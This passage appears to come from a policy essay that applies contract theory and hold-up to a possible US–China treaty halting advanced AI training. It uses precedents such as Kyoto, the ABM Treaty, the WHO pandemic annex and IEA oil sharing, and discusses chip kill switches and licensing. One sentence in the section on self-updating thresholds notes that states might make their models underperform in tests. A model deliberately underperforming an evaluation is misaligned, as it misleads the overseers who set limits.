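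The conference completed the missing rules in 39 decisions, known as the Marrakesh Accords. Japan ratified the following June, but Russia waited three years. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, as the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* records, and the protocol took effect on February 16, 2005, almost four years after Bush rejected it.

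Japan's forest credits were probably mostly compensation for having to reduce emissions in an economy that already used energy fairly efficiently. Without the credits, Japan might well have preferred to have no protocol.

Russia's behaviour looks much more like hold-up. It only had to keep its emissions at or below the 1990 level, and after the collapse of Soviet industry they were already about a third lower. The protocol would cost it almost nothing and give it spare allowances to sell. Yet Russia got a larger ceiling after the others had spent four years on the agreement, and a trade deal before it ratified.

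The European Union's change of position also suggests hold-up. The EU refused large forest credits at The Hague, when no single country could block the protocol, and accepted them eight months later, when Russia could. But Russia also had ordinary reasons to hesitate. It had expected to sell its spare allowances mainly to American companies, and the protocol was worth less to it without those buyers. The extra forest credits were also small compared with its spare allowances, which came to roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

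Nor did the concessions secure lasting cooperation. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave the protocol.

### Missile defences that did not exist yet

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Both governments feared that if one side built such defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Their negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day replace interceptor missiles, but they couldn't set detailed limits on weapons that nobody had invented. They agreed in Agreed Statement D that if defences based on "other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits and try to agree on them. The drafters of a halt treaty would have much the same problem with future training methods.

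Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The parties later disagreed about whether this ban already covered the technologies mentioned in Agreed Statement D.

| | Traditional, narrow reading | Broad reading of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a new kind of weapon in space | Banned | Allowed |
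| Testing a new kind of weapon at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying a new kind of weapon | Banned until both sides agree | Banned until both sides agree |

The question became urgent after 1983, when President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. Under the narrow reading, the Soviet Union could block tests of these weapons in space by withholding its consent. Under the broad reading, the United States could finish all its testing and would need Soviet consent only to deploy them.

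In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading on television. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for it. Allied governments and members of Congress protested. Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz said the broad reading was justified but the United States would keep to the narrow one in practice.

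A year later, Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep its testing of space weapons inside laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

Congress settled the question of testing before the two governments did. Senator Sam Nunn studied the records of the treaty's negotiation and Senate approval, and rejected the broad reading in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that would violate the narrow reading, which the Clinton administration formally restored in 1993. The treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. The defences it then built relied on interceptor missiles, which the treaty had covered explicitly. The deferred term caused years of argument, but the United States left to escape the terms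 that were clear.

Most of this was disagreement about the default outcome. Suppose a deal on testing would be worth 120 to the two states together. Without a deal, the United States gets 30 and the Soviet Union 65 under the narrow reading, and the reverse under the broad one. Under either reading, a deal would add 25 to their combined total. But if each state expects its own reading to prevail, each will insist on at least 65, and together they will demand at least 130, more than the deal is worth. An unclear default can therefore prevent a deal that either clear default would have allowed.

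The broad reading partly resembled hold-up, because the Soviet Union had restricted its defences for 13 years and the United States would have kept the benefit of that restraint while loosening its own limits. But the Soviet Union was also building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which it later admitted broke the treaty. Gorbachev's demand at Reykjavik is better understood as disagreement than as hold-up, because it was about the testing of space weapons itself.

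If a halt treaty leaves new training methods for later discussion, it needs to say whether developers may use them in the meantime.

### A pandemic treaty that waits for its annex

On May 20, 2025, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. They left the hardest part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing annex, for later. The annex is to specify how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and how they will get vaccines, tests and treatments in return. The main text only outlines this bargain. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

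Unlike the UN Charter, which took effect without its special agreements, the Pandemic Agreement does not open for signature until the members adopt the annex. Governments therefore don't have to promise samples before they know what they will get in return, but this also delays the rest of the agreement.

A country where an outbreak begins has leverage because it may have the only samples, and countries with large drug companies have leverage because they control most of the products. Indonesia used its leverage in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu abroad. It objected that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing influenza viruses and the benefits from them.

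In the current talks, developing countries want firm guarantees of benefits in return for access, while wealthier countries want rapid access and more freedom for their companies. Many of the open questions are technical. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom an advisory group would report to. They reached no consensus, though the mood was calm and a few delegations told Ramakrishnan there was no reason to rush.

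The members had hoped to adopt the annex at the World Health Assembly in May 2026 but missed that date. In June the WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged governments to finish what they had started. After another round in July, the WHO (2026) reported progress but said the members agreed they needed more talks.

Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* on November 2, as the ninth meeting opened, that France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, was joining the leadership of the annex negotiations. The meeting ended without a finished text. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, two years after the adoption of the main agreement (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

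So far this is mostly disagreement rather than hold-up. Each side objects to the other's terms themselves, and no government has had to build much on the agreement yet. The risk of hold-up would be far greater if a pandemic began before the annex was ready. Scientists would need samples within days, and countries without vaccine factories would need doses within months, so the countries with the samples and the countries with the factories could each demand concessions.

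In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026), of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts that the countries with samples have as much leverage as they hope, because companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. Love also argues that tying access to benefits hinders scientific collaboration, and that it may be impractical to trace which company used which sequence. Love would instead attach the obligation to share benefits to the authorisation and sale of finished products, where governments have reliable leverage over manufacturers.

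Love's argument does not rule out hold-up at the start of an outbreak, when only one country may have samples. But its general point is still useful, because an obligation is easier to enforce at a stage that nobody can avoid. A halt treaty that relied on developers to disclose their algorithms would have the problem Love describes, since rivals can discover the same methods independently, though they can't easily find another source of advanced chips.

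### An oil formula that nobody used

By contrast, the International Energy Agency (IEA) began with an agreement that left little for later bargaining. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped exports to the United States and the Netherlands, and the consuming countries competed for what was left. A year later, 16 of them founded the IEA, and their agreement set out in detail how to share oil in the next emergency.

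The main trigger was a fall in the group's oil supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption. Every member then had to cut its own consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the shortfall reached 12%. The members would cover the rest of the shortfall from emergency stocks, which each had to build in advance.

Suppose a group of members has lost 10% of its supplies, and one member normally consumes 100 units a day. Saving 7 units reduces its permitted consumption to 93. If its share of the remaining shortfall is 3 units, it must take those from its stocks, which leaves it entitled to 90 units of new supply. It must then pass on 5 units to other members if it is receiving 95, or can claim another 10 if it is receiving only 80.

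The founders also made it hard for a single government to block the system. Once the agency's staff found that supplies had fallen far enough, a committee and then the governing board reviewed the finding. The measures took effect unless a special majority of the board voted against them. The reviews could take up to eight days, and members then had 15 more to act. Even under this procedure, the fastest among these cases, a developer could complete about two thirds of a 35-day training run before a halt took full effect.

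Governments never used it. The Iranian revolution of 1979 cut world supplies by only about 4%, well below the trigger, but oil prices more than doubled. Sweden calculated that its shortfall was over 7% and asked for help under a rule for single countries, but the other members preferred to handle the request informally. In 1984 the IEA's members agreed on a more flexible way to coordinate the use of their stocks, a procedure they could start at any level of shortage. They have used discretionary releases since.

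| Year | Reason | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, from stocks and other measures |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels, then another 120 million |
| 2026 | Near closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

The main reason is that the formula measured physical shortages in particular countries, which its drafters feared, but the damage in 1979 came from the price, which rises for every importer however small its own shortage. Oil markets also changed. By the late 1980s companies traded a great deal of oil from day to day, so a country that lost one supplier could outbid others for another cargo. This made moving oil between countries by formula less useful, while releasing stocks could lower the price for everyone.

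Domestic politics probably contributed. Under the formula, a government might have to tell its public to use less so that foreigners could have more, which is much harder to defend at home than a stock release.

The shock of March 2026 was a harder test because it threatened to cause shortages as well as higher prices. Before the war in the Persian Gulf, about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of the world's consumption, had passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The members still chose a stock release. It was the largest in the agency's history, but its 400 million barrels would replace only about 20 days of that traffic.

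Governments could bargain over each release without much risk of hold-up because no member was essential. If one country refused to contribute, the others could release a little more, and any country could act alone, as the United States did on a large scale in 2022. Disagreement about whether prices justified a release could delay it but rarely prevent it. A halt would be much more vulnerable to hold-up, because extra restraint by other states would not make up for a training run in the United States or China.

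The 1974 agreement precisely defined the oil stocks each member had to hold, and this term has been valuable in every release. The requirement was 60 days of net oil imports, which the IEA later raised to 90. Governments argued about when and how to use the oil, but they already had it in storage. The theory of incomplete contracts would predict this. The parties could define the stocks and check them in advance, and the oil was useful under almost any rule for sharing it, whereas to write a formula for the crisis itself they had to predict what the crisis would be like.

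### Agreements built to be reopened

Scheduling the renegotiation may help if detailed terms can go out of date and open ones can lead to hold-up. In *Contracting Sovereignty* (2009), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt argue that when a complete settlement would fail, states can often sign and keep an incomplete agreement that they expect to renegotiate. They apply the work of Oliver Hart and others to former colonies, military bases and regional trade.

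Cooley (2000) had already used this approach in *Imperial Wreckage* to explain a surprising success. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia lost legal ownership of bases and other facilities it badly wanted to keep, including the harbours of its Black Sea Fleet in Crimea, which was part of Ukraine. The two countries split the rights to them, though many observers had expected Russia to take them back. Ukraine kept the control rights, meaning formal ownership and the power to lease or sell, while Russia paid for the use rights.

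Russia's 1997 lease of naval facilities in Crimea from Ukraine was to run for 20 years at about $98 million a year, and the parties left what would happen after 2017 to be settled later. Ukraine had leverage because Russia had no comparable port on the Black Sea. Russia had leverage too, because Ukraine depended on its gas, and Russia had cut off the supply in January 2009 during a price dispute. In 2010 the two governments extended the lease to 2042, and Ukraine got a discount of up to $100 per thousand cubic metres of gas.

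This combined hold-up with ordinary trade. Russia had invested in a harbour it could not move, so Ukraine could charge much more than the harbour was worth to anyone else. Russia's control of the gas supply gave it a similar advantage over Ukraine. But the bargaining also settled a real disagreement, because many Ukrainians wanted the fleet to leave. For a while, planned renegotiation worked as Cooley and Spruyt would expect. Neither side had to win the whole argument in 1997, and they reached a second agreement seven years before the first expired.

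In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and cancelled the lease on its naval base there. Ukraine held the formal rights, but Russia already had ships and troops in place. Russia's lease on the Baikonur space centre in Kazakhstan, which Cooley also discusses, survived. The two countries extended it in 2004, and it now runs until 2050. The two leases had much the same legal form, so that form can't explain why only one survived.

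Spruyt (2009) argues in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* that incomplete agreements last when the parties either have built institutions that keep producing joint gains or have no alternative partner. The United States lost its base in Uzbekistan in 2005 after Russia offered the Uzbek government a relationship with less interference in its internal affairs. Uzbekistan held the residual rights to the base and no longer needed the Americans. Spruyt observes that host countries often bargain successfully with the much more powerful United States because they hold these rights.

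The best evidence that such treaties can last comes from trade. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, was short and left major questions for later. One observer warned in 1958 that a serious recession might make it almost "a dead letter". Its members filled the gaps over several decades, and the Community grew into the European Union. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 was far longer and more exact. According to Spruyt, it hardly developed beyond its original terms. In 2020 its three members replaced it with an agreement that includes scheduled joint reviews.

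Unlike a bare promise to negotiate, the European agreement gave a commission and a court the right to fill many of its gaps, so one government could not reopen every question by refusing to agree. In the 1960s the court established that European law overrides national law, even while the French government was resisting any further transfer of power.

The European countries could accept open terms partly because no member dominated the others. Germany accounted for about a fifth of the Community's output, while the United States accounted for almost 85% of NAFTA's. Spruyt argues that Canada and Mexico insisted on detailed terms because they could not trust such a powerful partner with open ones. The balance of power therefore influenced both how complete each agreement was and how well it developed, so it is hard to attribute the result to incompleteness itself.

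The United States and China would meet only one of Spruyt's two conditions in a standby treaty. Neither could replace the other, because a halt that left out either one would soon fail. But they would have no equivalent of the European court and no history of joint gains from such an agreement. Each would also still have its own chips, much as Russia still had its fleet in Sevastopol, so either could resume training regardless of when the treaty scheduled the next round of talks.

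## Ways to limit hold-up without writing every term

Drafters can leave the substance of a term open and still limit hold-up by changing who pays for the preparations or how freely a state can make demands afterwards. Most of these remedies come from contracts between companies, so states need a substitute for the courts that enforce those contracts.

### Splitting the bill at the start

In the two-state example, A won't spend 30 on its verification system, because it would keep only 25 of the 50 that the system adds. If B agrees at signing to pay half the bill, each state pays 15 and gets 25, so each ends up 10 better off.

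This works because the states split the cost in the same proportion as they will later split the benefit, so A wants to build whatever is worth building for the two of them together. This holds even if the crisis may never come. If the chance of activation is q, A weighs a cost of 15 against an expected benefit of 25q, while the two states together weigh 30 against 50q. In both cases, building is worthwhile once q is above 60%.

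The two states may disagree about q. If A puts it at 90% and B at 40%, A expects a benefit of 22.5 and B only 10, so B will refuse to pay 15. But both would expect to gain if A paid 21 and B paid 9. Some division of the bill suits both states as long as the average of their estimates is above 60%.

Governments have shared this kind of cost before. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its signatories have jointly paid for most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories.

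Cost sharing works only if both sides can check what was spent. Under an equal split, A could claim to have spent 50 on a system that cost 30, and B would pay 25 instead of 15. Some of the most useful preparations involve no spending to share. When A tells B where its chips are, A becomes easier to attack, and no accountant can certify the size of that risk.

A subsidy can also encourage wasteful purchases. Suppose a spy satellite costs 25, adds 10 to the value of a halt and adds 20 to A's disagreement payoff. A would gain (10 + 20)/2 = 15, so it would buy the satellite at half price but not at full price. Together, the two states would spend 25 to gain 10. The treaty should therefore share the cost of equipment only if it is of little use without a halt.

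### A menu with prices

The parties can also agree in advance on a few possible halts and a price for each, and let one state choose among them when the crisis comes. Economists call this an option contract. In the menu below, A chooses, and each price covers B's extra loss compared with the light halt.

| Level of halt | Worth to A | Worth to B | A pays B | A keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light: ban only the largest training runs | 60 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
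| Medium: lower the threshold tenfold | 85 | 68 | 2 | 83 |
| Full: the halt in the earlier examples | 100 | 60 | 10 | 90 |

A chooses the full halt, which is also best for the two states together. In a milder scare, the three levels might be worth 50, 51 and 55 to A. It would then keep 50, 49 and 45, so it would choose the light halt, which would again be the best joint choice. The level of halt changes with the severity of the scare, without any bargaining.

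The menu also protects A's investment. The verification system raises the value of a full halt to A from 100 to 150, but the price stays at 10. A ends up with 150 − 10 − 30 = 110 if it builds the system and 90 if it doesn't, so it will build. B gets 70, which is 20 less than it would get by bargaining without a menu, so A would have to compensate B at signing. A payment of 30 would leave each state 10 better off than with no menu.

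Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that a simple contract of this kind can solve the hold-up problem completely. In their version, the seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. They assume a court can verify delivery. In a halt, "delivery" means B has stopped training, so a menu helps little unless the treaty has already settled what access inspectors will have.

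The prices can also go out of date. If a full halt turned out to cost B 30 more than a light one, rather than 10 more, A would still choose the full halt at the old price, although a medium halt would be worth 13 more to the two states together. They could renegotiate and share the 13 if they had time.

A more awkward problem is that fixed prices reward only preparations that help the state making them. Suppose that A's disclosure of its chips makes the halt worth 50 more to B, because B can now check that A has stopped. A would get 25 of that with open bargaining but gets nothing with the menu, because B owes it no more than before.

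The standard prediction is that a contract does nothing to encourage investments that directly benefit the other side if the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, tested this in a laboratory with 490 participants and found that option contracts led to significantly better investment than no contract. Participants apparently treated the agreed price as binding even when they could renegotiate it.

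Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, are less hopeful about the theory. They find that option contracts produce an efficient result when an investment improves the investor's own bargaining position by enough to outweigh the hold-up. Otherwise, efficiency is difficult and often impossible to achieve unless the parties have some signal of how much the investor has invested. If the signal is noisy, the contract needs penalties so harsh that a court might refuse to enforce them. An inspectorate's opinion of how candid a government has been would be a very noisy signal.

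### Thresholds that update themselves

When a term is a number, a formula can replace a menu. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year to a third of its previous level. A threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP could fall at the same rate, to 10²⁴/3ᵗ after t years. MIRI notes that the minimum size of cluster that needs monitoring would also have to shrink to a third each year. Its draft initially exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips.

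| Years after the start | Training threshold (FLOP) | Largest exempt cluster (H100s) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |

The formula reduces hold-up by tightening the limit without anyone's consent. A state that wants to keep training has to persuade the others to suspend the formula, instead of withholding its vote until they offer something in return.

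But inspectors couldn't enforce the formula for long. MIRI thinks clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and after about two and a half years the formula would cover even a single chip.

Progress is also uneven. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. A formula that assumed steady progress would take almost two years to catch up with another such jump. MIRI's draft bans research on better algorithms. If that ban worked perfectly, the formula would instead leave the threshold 27 times too low after three years.

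A formula based on measurement would avoid both errors. The draft lets its technical body test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds need to change. A treaty could instead adjust the threshold automatically by tying it to the smallest training run known to reach a set score. States that wanted a looser limit would then have a reason to hide their best methods or make their models underperform in the tests. The parties might also discover in the crisis that they had measured the wrong thing, as with the oil-sharing formula that the IEA never used.

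### Making refusal expensive

B might ignore the menu, and no court can stop it. B gets 70 if it accepts A's choice, but 115 if it refuses after A has built the verification system and the two bargain from scratch, so it gains 45 by refusing.

*Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) accepts that parties will renegotiate and uses the contract to control how they do it. The contract sets what happens if the talks fail and gives one side all the bargaining power. The paper shows that this can typically produce efficient investment.

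To see why, suppose that the provisional halt terms described earlier apply if talks fail, and that A has all the bargaining power. B then gets only what the provisional terms are worth to it, 50. It can spend 12 on making its data centres easier to inspect, which adds 30 to the value of a full halt. If 20 of that remains under the provisional terms, B gets 70 − 12 = 58 by investing, compared with 50 otherwise, so it invests. A receives everything else, including the full return on its own system, so it invests too. A gets 140 after its costs, which brings the joint total to 198, the most the two preparations can yield.

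The contract can shift bargaining power by making delay expensive for one side. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey suggest a penalty for delay or, equivalently, a deposit that this side gets back without interest once the two sides agree. This is much too weak for a halt, because at 5% interest a $100 billion deposit costs its owner about $96 million per week of delay, which a government would hardly notice in an AI crisis.

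Having to leave chips idle would be a heavier penalty. Under MIRI's draft, owners must switch off AI hardware whenever the technical body finds that inspectors can't adequately check what the hardware is doing. A state that stalled talks on inspection would therefore have to keep its own chips off in the meantime. As written, though, the draft lets China or the United States veto an order to switch off hardware.

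A state could also post a bond that it loses if it refuses to carry out the agreed terms. The bond must be larger if the state can get it back. If the loss is permanent, any bond above 45 stops B from refusing. If A can agree to return the bond, B can refuse and then offer to halt in exchange for it. The returned bond becomes part of the surplus that A and B split, so refusal costs B only half of the bond, and the bond must be above 90.

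Someone has to hold the bond and decide whether B has broken its promise or has honestly concluded that the alarm is false. A should not receive a forfeited bond, since it would then gain by making demands that B was sure to reject. A neutral bank would be better, but great powers may not believe that any bank is neutral. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so China is unlikely to leave a comparable sum within reach of the United States and its allies.

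### Compliance without cooperation

A state can keep to the letter of a treaty and still make it work badly. It might admit inspectors but delay their visas, or answer every question as briefly as possible. Hart and Moore (2008) call this "shading" and offer an explanation in *Contracts as Reference Points*.

"Contracts as Reference Points" argues that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. Each side hopes for the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less feels cheated and holds back the part of its performance that no court can enforce. For example, a judge can tell whether a wedding caterer served food but not whether the cake was good.

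In their model, a party does θ dollars of damage to the other for each dollar it falls short of the best outcome the contract allows, where θ is at most 1. Suppose a halt treaty lets A pay B anything from $0 to $20. If they settle on $10, A feels it has overpaid by $10 and B feels underpaid by $10. With θ at 0.5, each does $5 of damage. Any other payment in the range produces the same total damage, because the two grievances always add up to $20. Halving the range would halve the damage, and fixing the payment would eliminate it, but the parties could no longer adjust a fixed payment to events.

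Governments may not feel aggrieved the way a caterer would, but their officials and voters can. Hart and Moore say shading can also stand for other costs of flexibility, such as haggling. They predict parties will tend to fix the terms on which their interests conflict most, such as price, and leave the others open. For a halt treaty, this suggests settling the payments early and leaving inspection methods for later, since both sides have some interest in a method that works.

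Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea with 328 students in Zurich. In each round, a buyer chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible contract with a range of prices. Two sellers competed for the contract in an auction, which set the rigid price or the bottom of the range. The computer then drew the seller's cost, which had an 80% chance of being low. A rigid contract allowed trade only when the cost was low, while a flexible one allowed trade either way because the buyer could raise the price. The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 extra points and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

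| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts were paid more than sellers with rigid ones, yet chose low quality far more often. Buyers earned more with rigid contracts, but the combined profit was almost the same, 96.0 points against 96.1. The loss from shading roughly cancelled the benefit of being able to trade when the cost was high. With other costs and probabilities, either type of contract could have produced the higher combined profit.

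In one variation that matters for a treaty, the experimenters lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, which was still just high enough to allow trade when costs were high. The share of high-cost trades with normal quality rose from 70% to 95%. The narrower range kept most of the benefit of flexibility and avoided most of the resentment.

In the other variation, a computer set the terms instead of the auction. The rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell to 84%. Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition makes the terms seem legitimate, because a seller can't blame the buyer for a price the market set. The United States and China would negotiate a halt treaty without competition, so fixed terms would probably protect them less than the main experiment suggests.

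In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2024) propose writing social norms such as fair-mindedness and integrity into the contract as guiding principles. Both sides expect reasonable behaviour when something abnormal happens, but each has a self-serving idea of what is reasonable. In their model, shared principles reduce the resentment this causes.

A halt treaty could include the principle that a state may seek compensation for its losses but not a share of what others have invested. In the earlier case, where B loses 10 from a halt and bargains for 45, B could ask for only 10 under this principle. B could still exaggerate its losses, but it would have to defend its figure in public. The evidence for guiding principles comes from case studies and interviews with companies, which deal with each other far more often than two governments would in a single AI emergency.

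### Who can switch off the chips

All of these arrangements fail if the chips are in a country whose government refuses to stop them. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could use remote switches to disable chips when they can't verify compliance, but only on the orders of a council in which the chips' owner may have a veto. The notes to the draft mention stronger arrangements that the draft leaves out, all of which would give another state some physical control before any dispute began.

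One way to limit hold-up is a mutual shut-off, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's large clusters. Another is multi-party licensing, in which new chips would run only as long as several governments kept renewing their approval. A third is to put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty.

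The technology for chip locks is not ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of restrictions built into chips as low, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. It rates gathering chips into declared data centres as medium, and data-centre restrictions, including kill switches, as high. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. A year later, MIRI's draft still put ideal chip security two to five years away, and weaker versions possibly only months away.

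In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that versions of a chip "operating license" exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. States could install a switch in a data centre today, but the centre's guards could probably disconnect it. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors inside the buildings until a better switch was available.

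### The power of a key-holder

A lock on one state's chips gives power to whoever controls the lock. In the earlier example, A's threat of a general shutdown failed because B could leave the treaty and restart its chips. With a mutual shut-off, leaving would not let B restart them, so A's threat would be believable and A could use it to demand concessions unrelated to AI.

The shut-off that MIRI describes is permanent, which limits this danger a little. Using it would destroy the chips and invite retaliation, so it is poorly suited to winning small concessions. A reversible switch would be safer in an accident but easier to abuse, because its holder could turn the chips off for a day at a time, much as Russia could interrupt Ukraine's gas.

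With licensing, the risk of hold-up depends on how many approvals a chip needs. Suppose a country's permitted AI work is worth 12 a month. If two other governments must both approve, all three governments are essential, and each has a Shapley value of 4. If approval from any two of four governments is enough, the country keeps 7.2 and each of the four gets 1.2. But then two careless or friendly governments could license a dangerous training run even if the other two objected.

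The length of the licence also matters. A 90-day licence would leave time for two of the 35-day training runs described at the start. A 30-day licence would interrupt such a run, but it would also give each key-holder 12 chances a year to ask for something.

Licensing would also cover only chips that manufacturers built with locks. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, chips without locks would provide only about 6% of it after two years, but MIRI points out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Beijing might also refuse to buy locked chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold there, which Nvidia denied installing.

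Hosting the chips in third countries would shift the hold-up problem to the hosts. The host of a foreign data centre would have the same advantage that Russia had in Crimea because of its forces there. It could demand money to stop a training run, or take the chips and start its own. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. But each remaining government then becomes harder to do without. Spreading the chips among five hosts would limit what any one of them could seize, but a single site the size of Horinger could still exceed the training threshold.

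The United States and China might each agree to keep some of their chips where the other could disable them. This would work best if both had about as much to lose. The United States now has far more computing power, so China would have to either put a larger share of its own at risk or settle for being able to disable fewer American chips.

### When the threat of hold-up helps

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) models countries that repeatedly negotiate limits on emissions and invest in clean technology between negotiations. The agreements can't specify these investments. A country with better technology can cut its emissions more cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others expect it to cut more. Knowing this, countries invest too little when an agreement is short or about to expire. The treaty can offset this with stricter limits, which give countries a reason to invest in meeting them.

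A long agreement is the obvious remedy, but Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show that hold-up can also bring countries into a treaty. If the members could write investment into the contract, they would have no hold-up problem, but most countries would stay outside and enjoy the cleaner air without contributing. When they can't, only a large coalition finds a long commitment worthwhile. If one country stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to join. Investment falls in the meantime, which hurts the absent country too.

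Remedies for hold-up could weaken a country's incentive to join the treaty. Suppose a country saves 8 for each year it stays out. If the others would sign a 20-year treaty without it, it will stay out and save 8 every year. But if they would sign for only one year, and it would lose 10 from the resulting fall in investment, it does better to join at once. If cost sharing or a menu made short agreements work perfectly well, the country would lose little by staying out.

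The argument assumes that countries will meet again next year, but a halt may be needed only once. After activation, the members can't credibly threaten to do a poor job until B joins, because B would know that this risks the disaster they want to prevent.

The threat could still work during the standby period. Suppose a long treaty fixes A's payment at 40 and activation is likely enough for A to build its verification system. In a crisis B would get 100 as a member, compared with 90 if it had stayed out and A had built nothing, so B loses 10 by being outside. If joining costs B 2 a year in inspections and disclosure, it will join now only if it thinks the chance of a crisis in the next year is above 20%. A government that expects the crisis in ten years will keep waiting.

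The argument also concerns free riders, such as a country with a few data centres that would benefit from a halt whether or not it joined. It does not fit the United States or China. For example, a short treaty that excluded China would not punish it for free riding, because a halt without China would bring it very little benefit.

Harstad's own result applies better here, because a halt may need many extensions even if it begins only once. If the parties renewed it every 30 days, no state would want to spend two years training inspectors whose value it would have to renegotiate the following month. A longer first period would protect that spending, although Fearon argues that states bargain harder over terms that bind them for longer.
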